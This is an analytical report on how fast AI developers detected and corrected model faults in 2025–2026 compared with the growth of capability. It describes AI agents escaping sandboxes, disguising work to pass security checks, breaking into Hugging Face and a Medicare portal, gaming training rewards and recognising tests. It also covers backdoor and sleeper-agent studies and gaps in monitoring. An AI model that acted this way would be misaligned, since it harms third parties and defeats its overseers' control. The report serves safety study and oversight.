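According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), safety training based on conversations removed the misalignment completely in tests that resembled conversations, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests of agents.

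Another method, *inoculation prompting*, reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. During training, developers tell the model that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable in this case, then leave out that instruction when the model is in use. The idea is that a model with permission to exploit a flaw is less likely to learn that it is generally a dishonest assistant. Anthropic has begun using the method to train Claude.

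*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently reproduces the main result in a simpler setting. Reward hacking increased other misalignment, while inoculation prompting and tasks without exploitable flaws both reduced it. The researchers also tried to change the model's beliefs about reward hacking by training it on specially written documents. Tests suggested that the model had accepted the new beliefs, but the misalignment still spread. A developer who relied on those tests would have wrongly concluded that the fix had worked.

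Dubiński and colleagues looked for misalignment that ordinary tests miss. They trained models to write insecure code, a known cause of emergent misalignment, and applied several repairs. Then they asked the models unrelated questions, both in the usual way and with cues from the harmful training, such as a request to format the answer as computer code.

| Repair | Model | Misaligned answers in ordinary tests | Misaligned answers with a cue |
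|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing harmless examples with the insecure code (20% insecure) | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Training on 10,000 good examples afterwards | GPT-4o | near zero | 0.41% |
| Presenting the insecure code as teaching material | GPT-4.1 | near zero | 7.1% |

Training on good examples afterwards worked best, but a rate of 0.41% would still mean about 4,100 misaligned answers in a million conversations containing the cue. The researchers also knew which cues to try because they had deliberately created the fault. A developer who didn't know which training data had caused a problem would be unlikely to guess the cues.

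Inoculation prompting left similar traces, and even harmless instructions sometimes brought the misaligned behaviour back. It left fewer traces when the training was more like Anthropic's. In one experiment, when the test repeated the inoculation instruction, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time after training on another model's answers and 11.6% after training on its own. Including the model's written reasoning in training also helped. But these experiments used small-scale training on examples rather than reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training in Anthropic's study, so they can't show how much hidden misalignment remains in Claude.

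Examining the network's internal activity may help developers find such traces. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that instructions that revived the behaviour more strongly also produced internal activity closer to that produced by the inoculation instruction. Developers might use this similarity to choose better tests, though they would still need to know which instruction to compare.

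### Models that recognise tests

Researchers call a model's ability to tell that it is being tested *evaluation awareness*. A model with this ability may behave well only because it recognises the test, so a better score on a behavioural test is weaker evidence that a fix has worked.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported an attempt to stop models from secretly pursuing unintended goals. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about written rules against such behaviour before acting. Covert actions fell from around 13% to 0.4%, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested, and the researchers showed that this awareness reduced covert behaviour.

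Suppose a model acts covertly in 13% of the tests it mistakes for real situations and never in tests it recognises. For awareness of being tested to reduce the overall rate to 0.4% on its own, the model would have to recognise about 97% of the tests. The training therefore probably changed the models' behaviour, unless they recognised many tests without writing it down.

OpenAI and Apollo Research also examined a separate training run that focused on capabilities, without the training against covert behaviour. Evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during that run. On the same assumptions, this rise would reduce measured misbehaviour by about a fifth, even if the model behaved no better in real use. A developer who applied a fix during such a run could easily credit the fix with that reduction.

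Larger models aren't necessarily more aware that they're being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that awareness increased regularly with size across 15 models, the largest about 260 times the size of the smallest. But *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) finds no such pattern in 11 models from three families. In two of the families, the strongest internal sign of awareness either rose and fell or weakened as models grew. Both studies used open models, so neither can show how awareness develops in the leading closed ones.

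The way models recognise tests may change too as they get larger. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, found that smaller models relied on the format of a question, while larger ones often reasoned about the situation. A developer might therefore disguise a test well enough for one model but not for the next.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that testers now need to examine models' internal workings as well as their behaviour. Developers can also directly measure a model's awareness that it is being tested. In the Sonnet 5 experiment, Chen and colleagues rejected any repair that increased this awareness. This precaution is sensible, but its reliability depends on how well awareness is measured.

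### Larger models and new training methods

Hardware-driven growth in either sense mainly makes models larger, while software progress also changes how developers train them. If a fix carries over more easily when only the size changes, hardware-driven growth would help developers even if it gave them no extra rounds of trial and error.

Chen and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for this idea. They applied the agents' methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as those the agents had worked on, and the methods still produced improvements. If the amount of training text grew in proportion to the model, a 4.7-fold increase in size would take about 22 times as much training compute. Better chips alone, improving 1.4 times a year, would take about nine years to provide that much, while compute growing fourfold a year would take a little over two. But the original models were small,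 with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. The experiment also tested whether the same repair method worked again in a larger model, rather than following one repaired model as it grew.

Experience with Claude 4 also fits the idea. Safety training on conversations was enough while people mostly used the models for conversation, but it failed when developers trained and used models as agents. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training for new capabilities is changing quickly, so developers can't assume their usual safety data will keep working.

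But planted faults can become harder to remove as models grow, even when the training method stays the same. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to misbehave only when a trigger appeared. The behaviour could survive standard safety training, including training designed to remove it, as *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes. The behaviour was most persistent in the largest models tested.

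A newer experiment, reported in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), supports this. Researchers altered the text that models first learned from so that a trigger would cause harmful behaviour. The trigger worked more often in larger models at every stage of training. The altered models performed as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks, with average benchmark scores of 58.5% and 58.3% at 4 billion parameters, so a normal test would not have revealed the fault. These were deliberate attacks on fairly small models, and model size may affect accidental faults differently.

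Fixes can also survive some further training. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents kept much of their safety training after being trained to be more helpful. The improvements that Kutasov and colleagues made also lasted through reinforcement learning, but that training was itself meant to make the model less harmful. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their repairs would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, a harder test that is closer to how developers now improve their models.

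*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) comes closest to separating the effects of model size and safety training. Larger chat models had seemed better protected against learning harmful behaviour, so the researchers used the same training conditions on versions that had not been safety-trained. They concluded that the protection came from safety training and not from size alone. They did not test whether a repair developed for one model would work in another.

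None of these studies tests the same fix while varying model size and training method separately. Researchers could plant the same fault in several models, develop a fix in the smallest, and apply it to a larger model with the same training, a model of the same size with different training, and a larger model with different training. They would also need checks that weren't used to develop the fix, since a larger model might pass the old ones only because it is better at recognising them. The available results make it plausible that fixes carry over more easily when only size changes, but they don't show how much more easily, or whether the advantage would last over a thousandfold increase in compute.

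## How developers corrected real systems in 2025 and 2026

Unlike researchers who plant a fault in a model, developers usually don't know what faults to look for in the models they deploy. They have discovered some faults only after a model had flattered its users or broken into another company's computers. OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough dates from these failures to estimate how long a correction round takes in practice and how often a similar fault comes back.

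### A rollback in five days

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the problem was clear by Sunday. That night staff changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

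OpenAI could have caught the fault before launch, because some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, the small group of users who tried the update liked it, and no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update and later called this the wrong decision. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Wentworth had warned of this weakness in training on human ratings.

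The rollback was quick because OpenAI still had the old model and could restore it without understanding the fault. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, that it was still testing new fixes. The company also added sycophancy tests to its release process and decided that bad behaviour could block a launch.

### Agents that left their sandboxes

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI staff tried out a model that could work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they hit a restriction in their *sandbox*, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. The new one often kept trying. In one task, it was supposed to post its results only on an internal channel, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and posted them on a public website. In another, it disguised part of its work to get past a security check.

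OpenAI paused access to the model. Staff turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one separately. They restored limited access several weeks before OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) on 20 July. When staff replayed situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor.

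Correcting the model couldn't undo everything it had done. It had posted an improvement for the NanoGPT speedrun, and OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the improvement and used it in later records. That did no harm, but a leak of something dangerous would have been just as hard to take back.

On 21 July, a day after describing these lessons, OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Agents taking a cybersecurity test had escaped their sandbox, and they entered Hugging Face's main systems on 11 July. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. It disclosed the attack on 16 July, five days before OpenAI's announcement, without knowing who was behind it, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts. OpenAI had also missed or failed to act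 on several warning signs in the weeks before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI had not applied the lessons from the long-running model everywhere they were needed. The company explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of leading models and on their main training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It had not monitored every run in which a model used software tools.

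OpenAI responded by immediately halting research runs in which leading models could execute code or reach the internet, then restarting them one by one under stricter controls. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. A new monitoring system now checks all training and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the break-in. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

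Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that the investigation's computing cost was $4 million to $15 million, which is cheap by the industry's standards. The lost time probably mattered more to OpenAI.

Meanwhile OpenAI was preparing a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, which came from the company's largest training run so far, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's development on 7 August because of the model's hacking ability. OpenAI released it 27 days later. The corrections therefore had to work in a larger system less than two months after the break-in.

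OpenAI's own tests suggest that the corrections worked. Staff used the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident and added tempting targets outside the assignment. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) calls Astra "our most aligned model to date". But OpenAI designed this test around a known incident, so a perfect score is weaker evidence of how Astra would behave in situations that nobody had anticipated.

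### The September pause and a shelved model

Within three weeks of Astra's release, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. In a statement in The Tribune, OpenAI described repairs to these flaws and said no agent had found an easy route to the internet that would also have hidden its activity from the monitors. Testing this way was better than waiting for another company to report a break-in. It also showed how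 many flaws had remained after the repairs of July and August.

On 22 October, the outside reviewers METR and Redwood Research reported several more weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of these weaknesses to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

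In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. At the start of September, OpenAI had praised the original Astra for improving in this respect. Finding the fault before release is how trial and error should work, but the case also suggests that good behaviour in one model may not carry over to its successor.

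In June 2026 OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, but OpenAI did not learn of it until August. The Straits Times reports that the company has been reviewing its models' past activity since the Hugging Face incident and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

### Anthropic's older breaches

OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to scan about 141,000 of its own transcripts. Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The earliest dated to April, according to Anadolu Agency. The instructions for each test said that the model had no internet access, but an outside partner's misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic disclosed the incidents on 30 July.

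That scan had missed a set of transcripts. In August, while collecting material for METR, staff found a fourth incident from January that involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. By then Anthropic had released Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5. A much wider search of 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

Anthropic's diagnosis changed as well. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. When researchers re-ran parts of the worst incident with clearer evidence, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged more possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now regrets relying so heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs. If staff had kept to the first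 diagnosis, they might have closed the internet connection without correcting the models' recklessness.

Developers have made severely harmful actions less frequent but haven't eliminated them. In a simulation based on the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic couldn't identify a single cause, though it thinks changes in training explain some of the improvement. It also found that its new live monitors would reliably catch such behaviour, but that one type of after-the-fact monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

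Anthropic had to stop some work too. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic believed its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that the company had paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning. Most of that training had resumed by then, but some was still waiting for manual review or a better monitor.

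### When training tasks multiply faster than checks

Anthropic made other corrections before the breaches became known. In February 2026, staff noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was learning to game its rewards during training. They went back to a version from three days earlier, changed the tasks and resumed training. This round of correction was very short because staff were watching for that fault and had kept a copy of the model from before it appeared.

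By spring, Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than its staff and software could check them. A person had to decide what to do about each task the software flagged, and flawed tasks piled up. In April the company froze all changes to its training tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the system. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use for problems such as exploitable scoring or broken instructions. After the overhaul, some reviewers still wrongly dismissed warnings and left flawed tasks in training.

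Anthropic suspects that flaws of this kind contributed to the breaches. To test this, researchers trained a model on 80 real tasks that it could exploit. In simulations, the model escaped its sandbox and attacked other companies' systems. The experiment makes flawed tasks a plausible cause of the breaches, though Anthropic doesn't claim they were the only one.

New training tasks are part of software progress, and Anthropic added them faster than people could correct them. If the company had improved its models only by training them on more chips, its reviewers would have had fewer new tasks to check, though larger models might still have found new ways to exploit the old tasks.

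### The length of a correction round

The table lists the dates for each case. A fault counts as "similar" if the same model or a later one misbehaved in broadly the same way, even if it exploited a different weakness.

| Case | Fault | Detection | Disclosure | Correction or resumption | Similar fault afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | 27 April | 29 April | Old version back by 29 April | No similar withdrawal known |
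| OpenAI's long-running model | First half of 2026 | During limited internal use | 20 July 2026 | Limited access back several weeks before 20 July | Yes, in July and September |
| Hugging Face break-in | 11–13 July 2026 | By 13 July (Hugging Face), by 21 July (OpenAI) | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) | Two-week pause; largest run restarted 28 August | Yes, in September |
| Three Anthropic breaches | From April 2026 | July | 30 July | Most training resumed by 31 August | Yes, less often, in simulations |
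| Fourth Anthropic breach | January 2026 | August | September | Same measures as for the other three | Yes, from April, before anyone had found this one |
| Medicare portal access | June 2026 | August | September | No separate date | Yes, other unauthorised access in July |
| OpenAI's September escape | 20 September 2026 | The same day | By 25 September | Training resumed 1 October | Too early to judge |
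| GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | Before release | 28 September, in the press | Release shelved | Does not apply |

Once a developer knew about a fault, it could usually contain the immediate danger within days. Resuming normal work took longer: 11 days in September, and more than five weeks from when OpenAI named its models as the cause of the Hugging Face break-in. Detection times varied much more, from hours to about seven months. Three months per round of correction is therefore a reasonable middle assumption for planning, although an obvious chatbot fault takes far less time and a breach that nobody has noticed takes much more.

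New models arrive quickly by comparison. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the lead changed hands 17 times from February 2024 through June 2026, and the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks. The Hugging Face round, from break-in to the restart of the largest run, took 48 days, or almost exactly one such period. The January breach at Anthropic remained hidden for more than four. (The lead may pass between companies by a small margin, so this isn't how often any one developer replaces its best model.)

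The next table shows how much effective compute would grow during these delays at the illustrative rates used earlier (1.4x, 4x and 12x a year).

| Interval | Length | Better chips only | Compute from all causes | Compute and software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, release to rollback | 5 days | 1.005× | 1.02× | 1.03× |
| September pause | 11 days | 1.01× | 1.04× | 1.08× |
| Hugging Face break-in to restart | 48 days | 1.05× | 1.20× | 1.39× |
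| Medicare access to detection | about 2 months | 1.06× | 1.26× | 1.51× |
| January breach to detection | about 7 months | 1.22× | 2.24× | 4.26× |

Growth in effective compute made little difference to the two shortest rounds. It mattered most for the fault that stayed hidden longest, because at the combined rate, leading systems' effective compute would have more than quadrupled before anyone knew about the fault. At 12 times a year, effective compute grows 1.4-fold in seven weeks, as much as better chips alone would provide in a year. If each new leader were a step of that size and only chips improved, the median leader would stay on top for about a year. Developers could then complete seven rounds as long as the Hugging Face one before the next leader took over.

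Recent progress has moved further from that course. METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. Anthropic's models now improve almost twice as much during a correction round of the same length.

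The company paused some kinds of training but still finished training three unreleased models between July and October. A pause at OpenAI also didn't oblige Anthropic to wait, which is one reason for proposals to slow AI development at several companies together.

### How much reassurance to take from this

A good deal of evidence supports the hopeful reading. None of these failures caused irreversible damage on a large scale, and each one that developers found led to changes. Detection improved too. Another company discovered the July break-in, but OpenAI caught the September escape itself and stopped training the same day. OpenAI also turned failures from internal use into tests for later models, and Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of old transcripts for faults it had missed. Developers completed several rounds of correction in one summer, even though AI was improving much faster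 than better chips alone would allow.

Yet a similar fault appeared after three of the four corrections old enough to judge, twice in real systems and once in simulations. OpenAI fixed each sandbox hole, and models later found different ones, as happens with most complicated software. The pattern looks worse if one counts the fault as the models' willingness to go around restrictions, which survived several rounds of correction. That description seems closer to the danger, because a more capable model can find holes that a weaker one would miss.

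Developers also gained some of their time by stopping work, which had little to do with slow progress. They could stop because the faults were visible, the companies were willing to bear the cost and the pauses lasted only weeks. A company under more pressure from competitors might have continued. A pause of 11 days wouldn't have been enough if the right repair had taken a year.

Most of these incidents took place during cybersecurity tests that ran without the usual safeguards. The models had been asked to attack computers but went further than they were supposed to. Ordinary users were much less likely to encounter such behaviour, so the number of incidents is a poor guide to how often models misbehave in everyday work.

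### The faults that leave no record

A public record of corrections includes only faults that somebody has found, so it makes detection look faster than it is. Suppose developers find half of all faults within a week and the other half only after five years. Anyone who studied the first year would see only the quick discoveries and conclude that finding a fault takes about a week.

If Anthropic staff hadn't collected extra transcripts for METR, the fourth breach, from January, would still be unknown, and the company's record would look better. The later search of 481 million transcripts makes it less likely that another such breach went unnoticed. But the search began by looking for signs of internet access, so it couldn't be expected to find faults that left none, such as subtly poor advice or flawed research.

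Some successful corrections also go unreported. Anthropic's three-day rollback in February became public only at the end of August, and developers presumably correct many faults during training without announcing them. The share of public cases in which a fault returned therefore isn't a failure rate for corrections in general. Public cases leave out routine repairs, which could make the share too high, and hidden faults, which could make it too low.

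Independent reviewers can fill some of these gaps if they have enough access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's own internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but made no redactions. METR later got much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative.

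Even so, outside reviewers have raised disagreements that a company's own report would not. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR has also agreed to investigate the four breaches, initially for eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

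The faults that worry safety researchers most would be the hardest to find in any such review. Anthropic found no sign that Claude had tried to conceal its actions in the four breaches. OpenAI's long-running model disguised part of its work from a security check, but told the user it was doing so. Developers have so far practised correction mainly on models that left readable evidence of their actions, and a model that tried to leave none might not appear in the record at all.

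## Forecasts of the trajectories and the time each leaves for correction

In 2025 and 2026, developers usually contained a fault within days of noticing it, but they sometimes took months to notice. Whether that is quick enough depends on how fast AI improves. Hardly anyone has asked forecasters how likely hardware alone is to drive that improvement. Most forecasts instead give a date by which AI will reach some level of ability. These dates still help, because a forecast that AI will take over AI research in 2027 or 2028 leaves little room for slow, hardware-driven growth.

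### What forecasters expected to speed up

A small survey from August 2025 comes closest to addressing hardware directly. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 8 people with experience of forecasting AI and 10 *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in general forecasting tournaments. The main question was whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. If it did, AI would progress three times as fast as it had in those six years, and a three-month round of correction would span nine months of progress at the earlier pace.

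The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups thought the growth of physical compute was unlikely to speed up much, and that post-training was the part of the work most likely to accelerate. So they expected any surprise speed-up to come from software. But compute and software could also keep growing together as they had before, so these low figures aren't a forecast of hardware-driven growth.

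The respondents also said how their answers would change if AI passed certain tests. Assuming that AI beat human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, the two groups gave similar answers, 20.5% and 18%. They disagreed far more about consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling within a year, the median expert gave a probability of more than 18% and the median superforecaster less than 0.5%. METR calls the results only suggestive because there were just 18 respondents and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

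### If compute grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tried to work out what a shortage of compute would do. They measured capability by *time horizon*, METR's term for the longest software tasks an AI system can complete, in this case half the time. In their model, growth in compute matters twice, because developers use compute both to train models and to find better software:

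growth of software efficiency = *r* × growth of experimental compute

growth of time horizon = *s* × (growth of training compute + growth of software efficiency)

Here *r* is the return to research, and *s* is the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1%, estimated at about 0.45. If *r* and *s* stay constant and both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, halving that rate halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

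From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year, and OpenAI's compute grew at nearly the same rate. If compute grew only through better chips, at 1.4-fold a year, the horizon would therefore grow at about that rate and double roughly every two years. Going from eight-hour tasks to tasks that take a person a month would take about 9 years, enough for 36 three-month rounds of correction, compared with about 2.6 years and 10 rounds at the old rate.

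Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections instead of calculating that case. In those projections, compute keeps growing at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. On that path, AI reaches 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown.

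They checked the model against two open model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the horizon rose fairly steadily with training compute but levelled off somewhat in the largest models. When they allowed for this, the delay to week-long tasks grew from two years to seven.

The model assumes that software research is always limited by a shortage of compute and never by a shortage of researchers. The modelers point out that this rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start. Their forecast therefore describes how slowly AI might advance if automated researchers can't make up for missing chips, but it isn't evidence that they can't.

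*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time-horizon measure, gives an intermediate forecast in which limits on compute slow the trend somewhat and more investment in algorithms partly offsets this. It also predicts that AI will take over a substantial part of AI research once horizons reach tens of hours.

### Limits on electricity and money

Forecasts of electricity supply suggest that compute can't keep growing at its recent pace for long. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the world's largest data centres had a capacity of 36 gigawatts in 2024, and the median expert expects 92 by the end of 2030. Superforecasters expect 86, and the International Energy Agency projects 62 to 108. Growth from 36 to 92 gigawatts is about 17% a year, while the world's stock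 of AI chips has been growing 3.3-fold a year.

AI developers can get around this for a while by taking capacity from other uses and by buying chips that do more work per watt. As an invented example, suppose AI used a tenth of the capacity in 2024 and uses all of it in 2030, and that chips do 1.4 times as much work per watt each year. AI's total computing power would then grow about 190-fold in six years, or 2.4 times a year. After that, AI would have no more capacity to take from other uses, and growth would fall to about 1.6 times a year. A single developer could still grow faster by gaining share from its rivals.

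Money could also run short. Cunningham and colleagues say AI companies could "run out of GDP", meaning that the economy doesn't grow fast enough to pay for ever larger research budgets. They also report that developers have cancelled $85 billion of American data-centre projects in three years. However, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) report in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the leading AI company's yearly revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If that continued, companies could pay for a great deal of growth from sales. But if AI gained only 2 points a year, revenue would rise by about 40% a year at the same ratio, and investors might lose patience. A slowdown could therefore make money scarcer and slow AI further.

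These limits make slower growth in compute fairly likely by the end of the decade. Hardware-driven growth in the strict sense would most naturally arise from such a slowdown, because developers would be left with only the gains from better chips. But researchers could still improve software, and the limits may arrive too late to matter if AI takes over AI research first.

### When AI might take over AI research

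Forecasts of that date range from next year to the middle of the century. The most distant dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a spring 2026 survey. It set a demanding standard for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the ability to outdo most professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. METR's *Notes* lists a simple model by Thomas Kwa from February 2026 that forecasts when AI will do 99% of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who in May estimated the chance that AI would soon be able to build its own successor.

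The shortest forecasts followed METR's November report of a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic. METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts sharply earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, less than three months after publishing their previous ones. Paul Christiano, who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September, gave an even more alarming forecast of a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, according to a Japanese article from HeadTopics (2026).

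| Forecaster | Made in | Event | Forecast | Three-month rounds from mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, in HeadTopics | November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government | One in three within a year | 4 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | A company would rather keep its AI researchers than the best human ones | Likely during 2027 | 4 at most |
| Clark, in Cunningham and colleagues | May 2026 | AI could build its successor on its own | 60% by the end of 2028 | 8 |
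| Kwa, in METR's *Notes* | February 2026 | AI does 99% of AI research | About 2032 | about 22 |
| Median expert, Forecasting Research Institute | Spring 2026 | AGI, if it arrives by 2100 | 2050 | about 94 |

The table overstates the disagreement because the forecasts are of different events. A company could automate its research years before AI outdid professionals in every other field. But even forecasts of similar events are years apart, and forecasters' recent accuracy doesn't show which of them to believe. When Epoch AI checked predictions about AI progress in 2025, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 had done about as well as people who expected it later. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, which describes a July 2025 workshop, also reports that experts disagreed about how likely automated research was to bring rapid acceleration.

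Lifland and colleagues extended several trends. The trend in *research taste*, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running, pointed to the summer of 2027. Staff members' reports of their own productivity pointed to the middle of 2028, and the share of Anthropic's research done by AI pointed to late 2027. Anthropic rated Claude as leading under 1% of its AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August, though it used its own models to make the ratings.

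Their previous model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would already be speeding up progress as much as METR's report implied, even with the settings of the author who expected the fastest progress. They were right to revise it, but such a bad failure is also a reason to be cautious about the revised model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

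### How solid the evidence of acceleration is

METR's estimate for Anthropic ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes all developers' models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate also depends heavily on models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the acceleration is obvious but concedes that the public models alone could show a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with the old rate before and after it. Developers would lose some time only once from a single jump, but would lose time in every round of correction if the rate had changed lastingly.

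Outsiders can't settle this because of Anthropic's redactions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

The Indian Express reported that staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If the newer model scores less than five points higher on the capabilities index, reported productivity rose by more than the 15% per point that Cunningham and colleagues calculated as the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. But the same doubts apply to these self-reports as to the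 earlier ones.

The 2025 survey now looks too cautious. Its respondents compared future progress with the years before 2024, whereas METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate that leading models were already improving about twice as fast by then. Multiplying the two speed-ups gives nearly four times the pre-2024 pace for Anthropic and just under three times for all developers. This calculation is rough, because the 2024 speed-up may have been a statistical accident and the survey required the faster pace to last for two years. Even so, a figure as low as 8% is hard to defend.

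### How likely hardware-driven growth is

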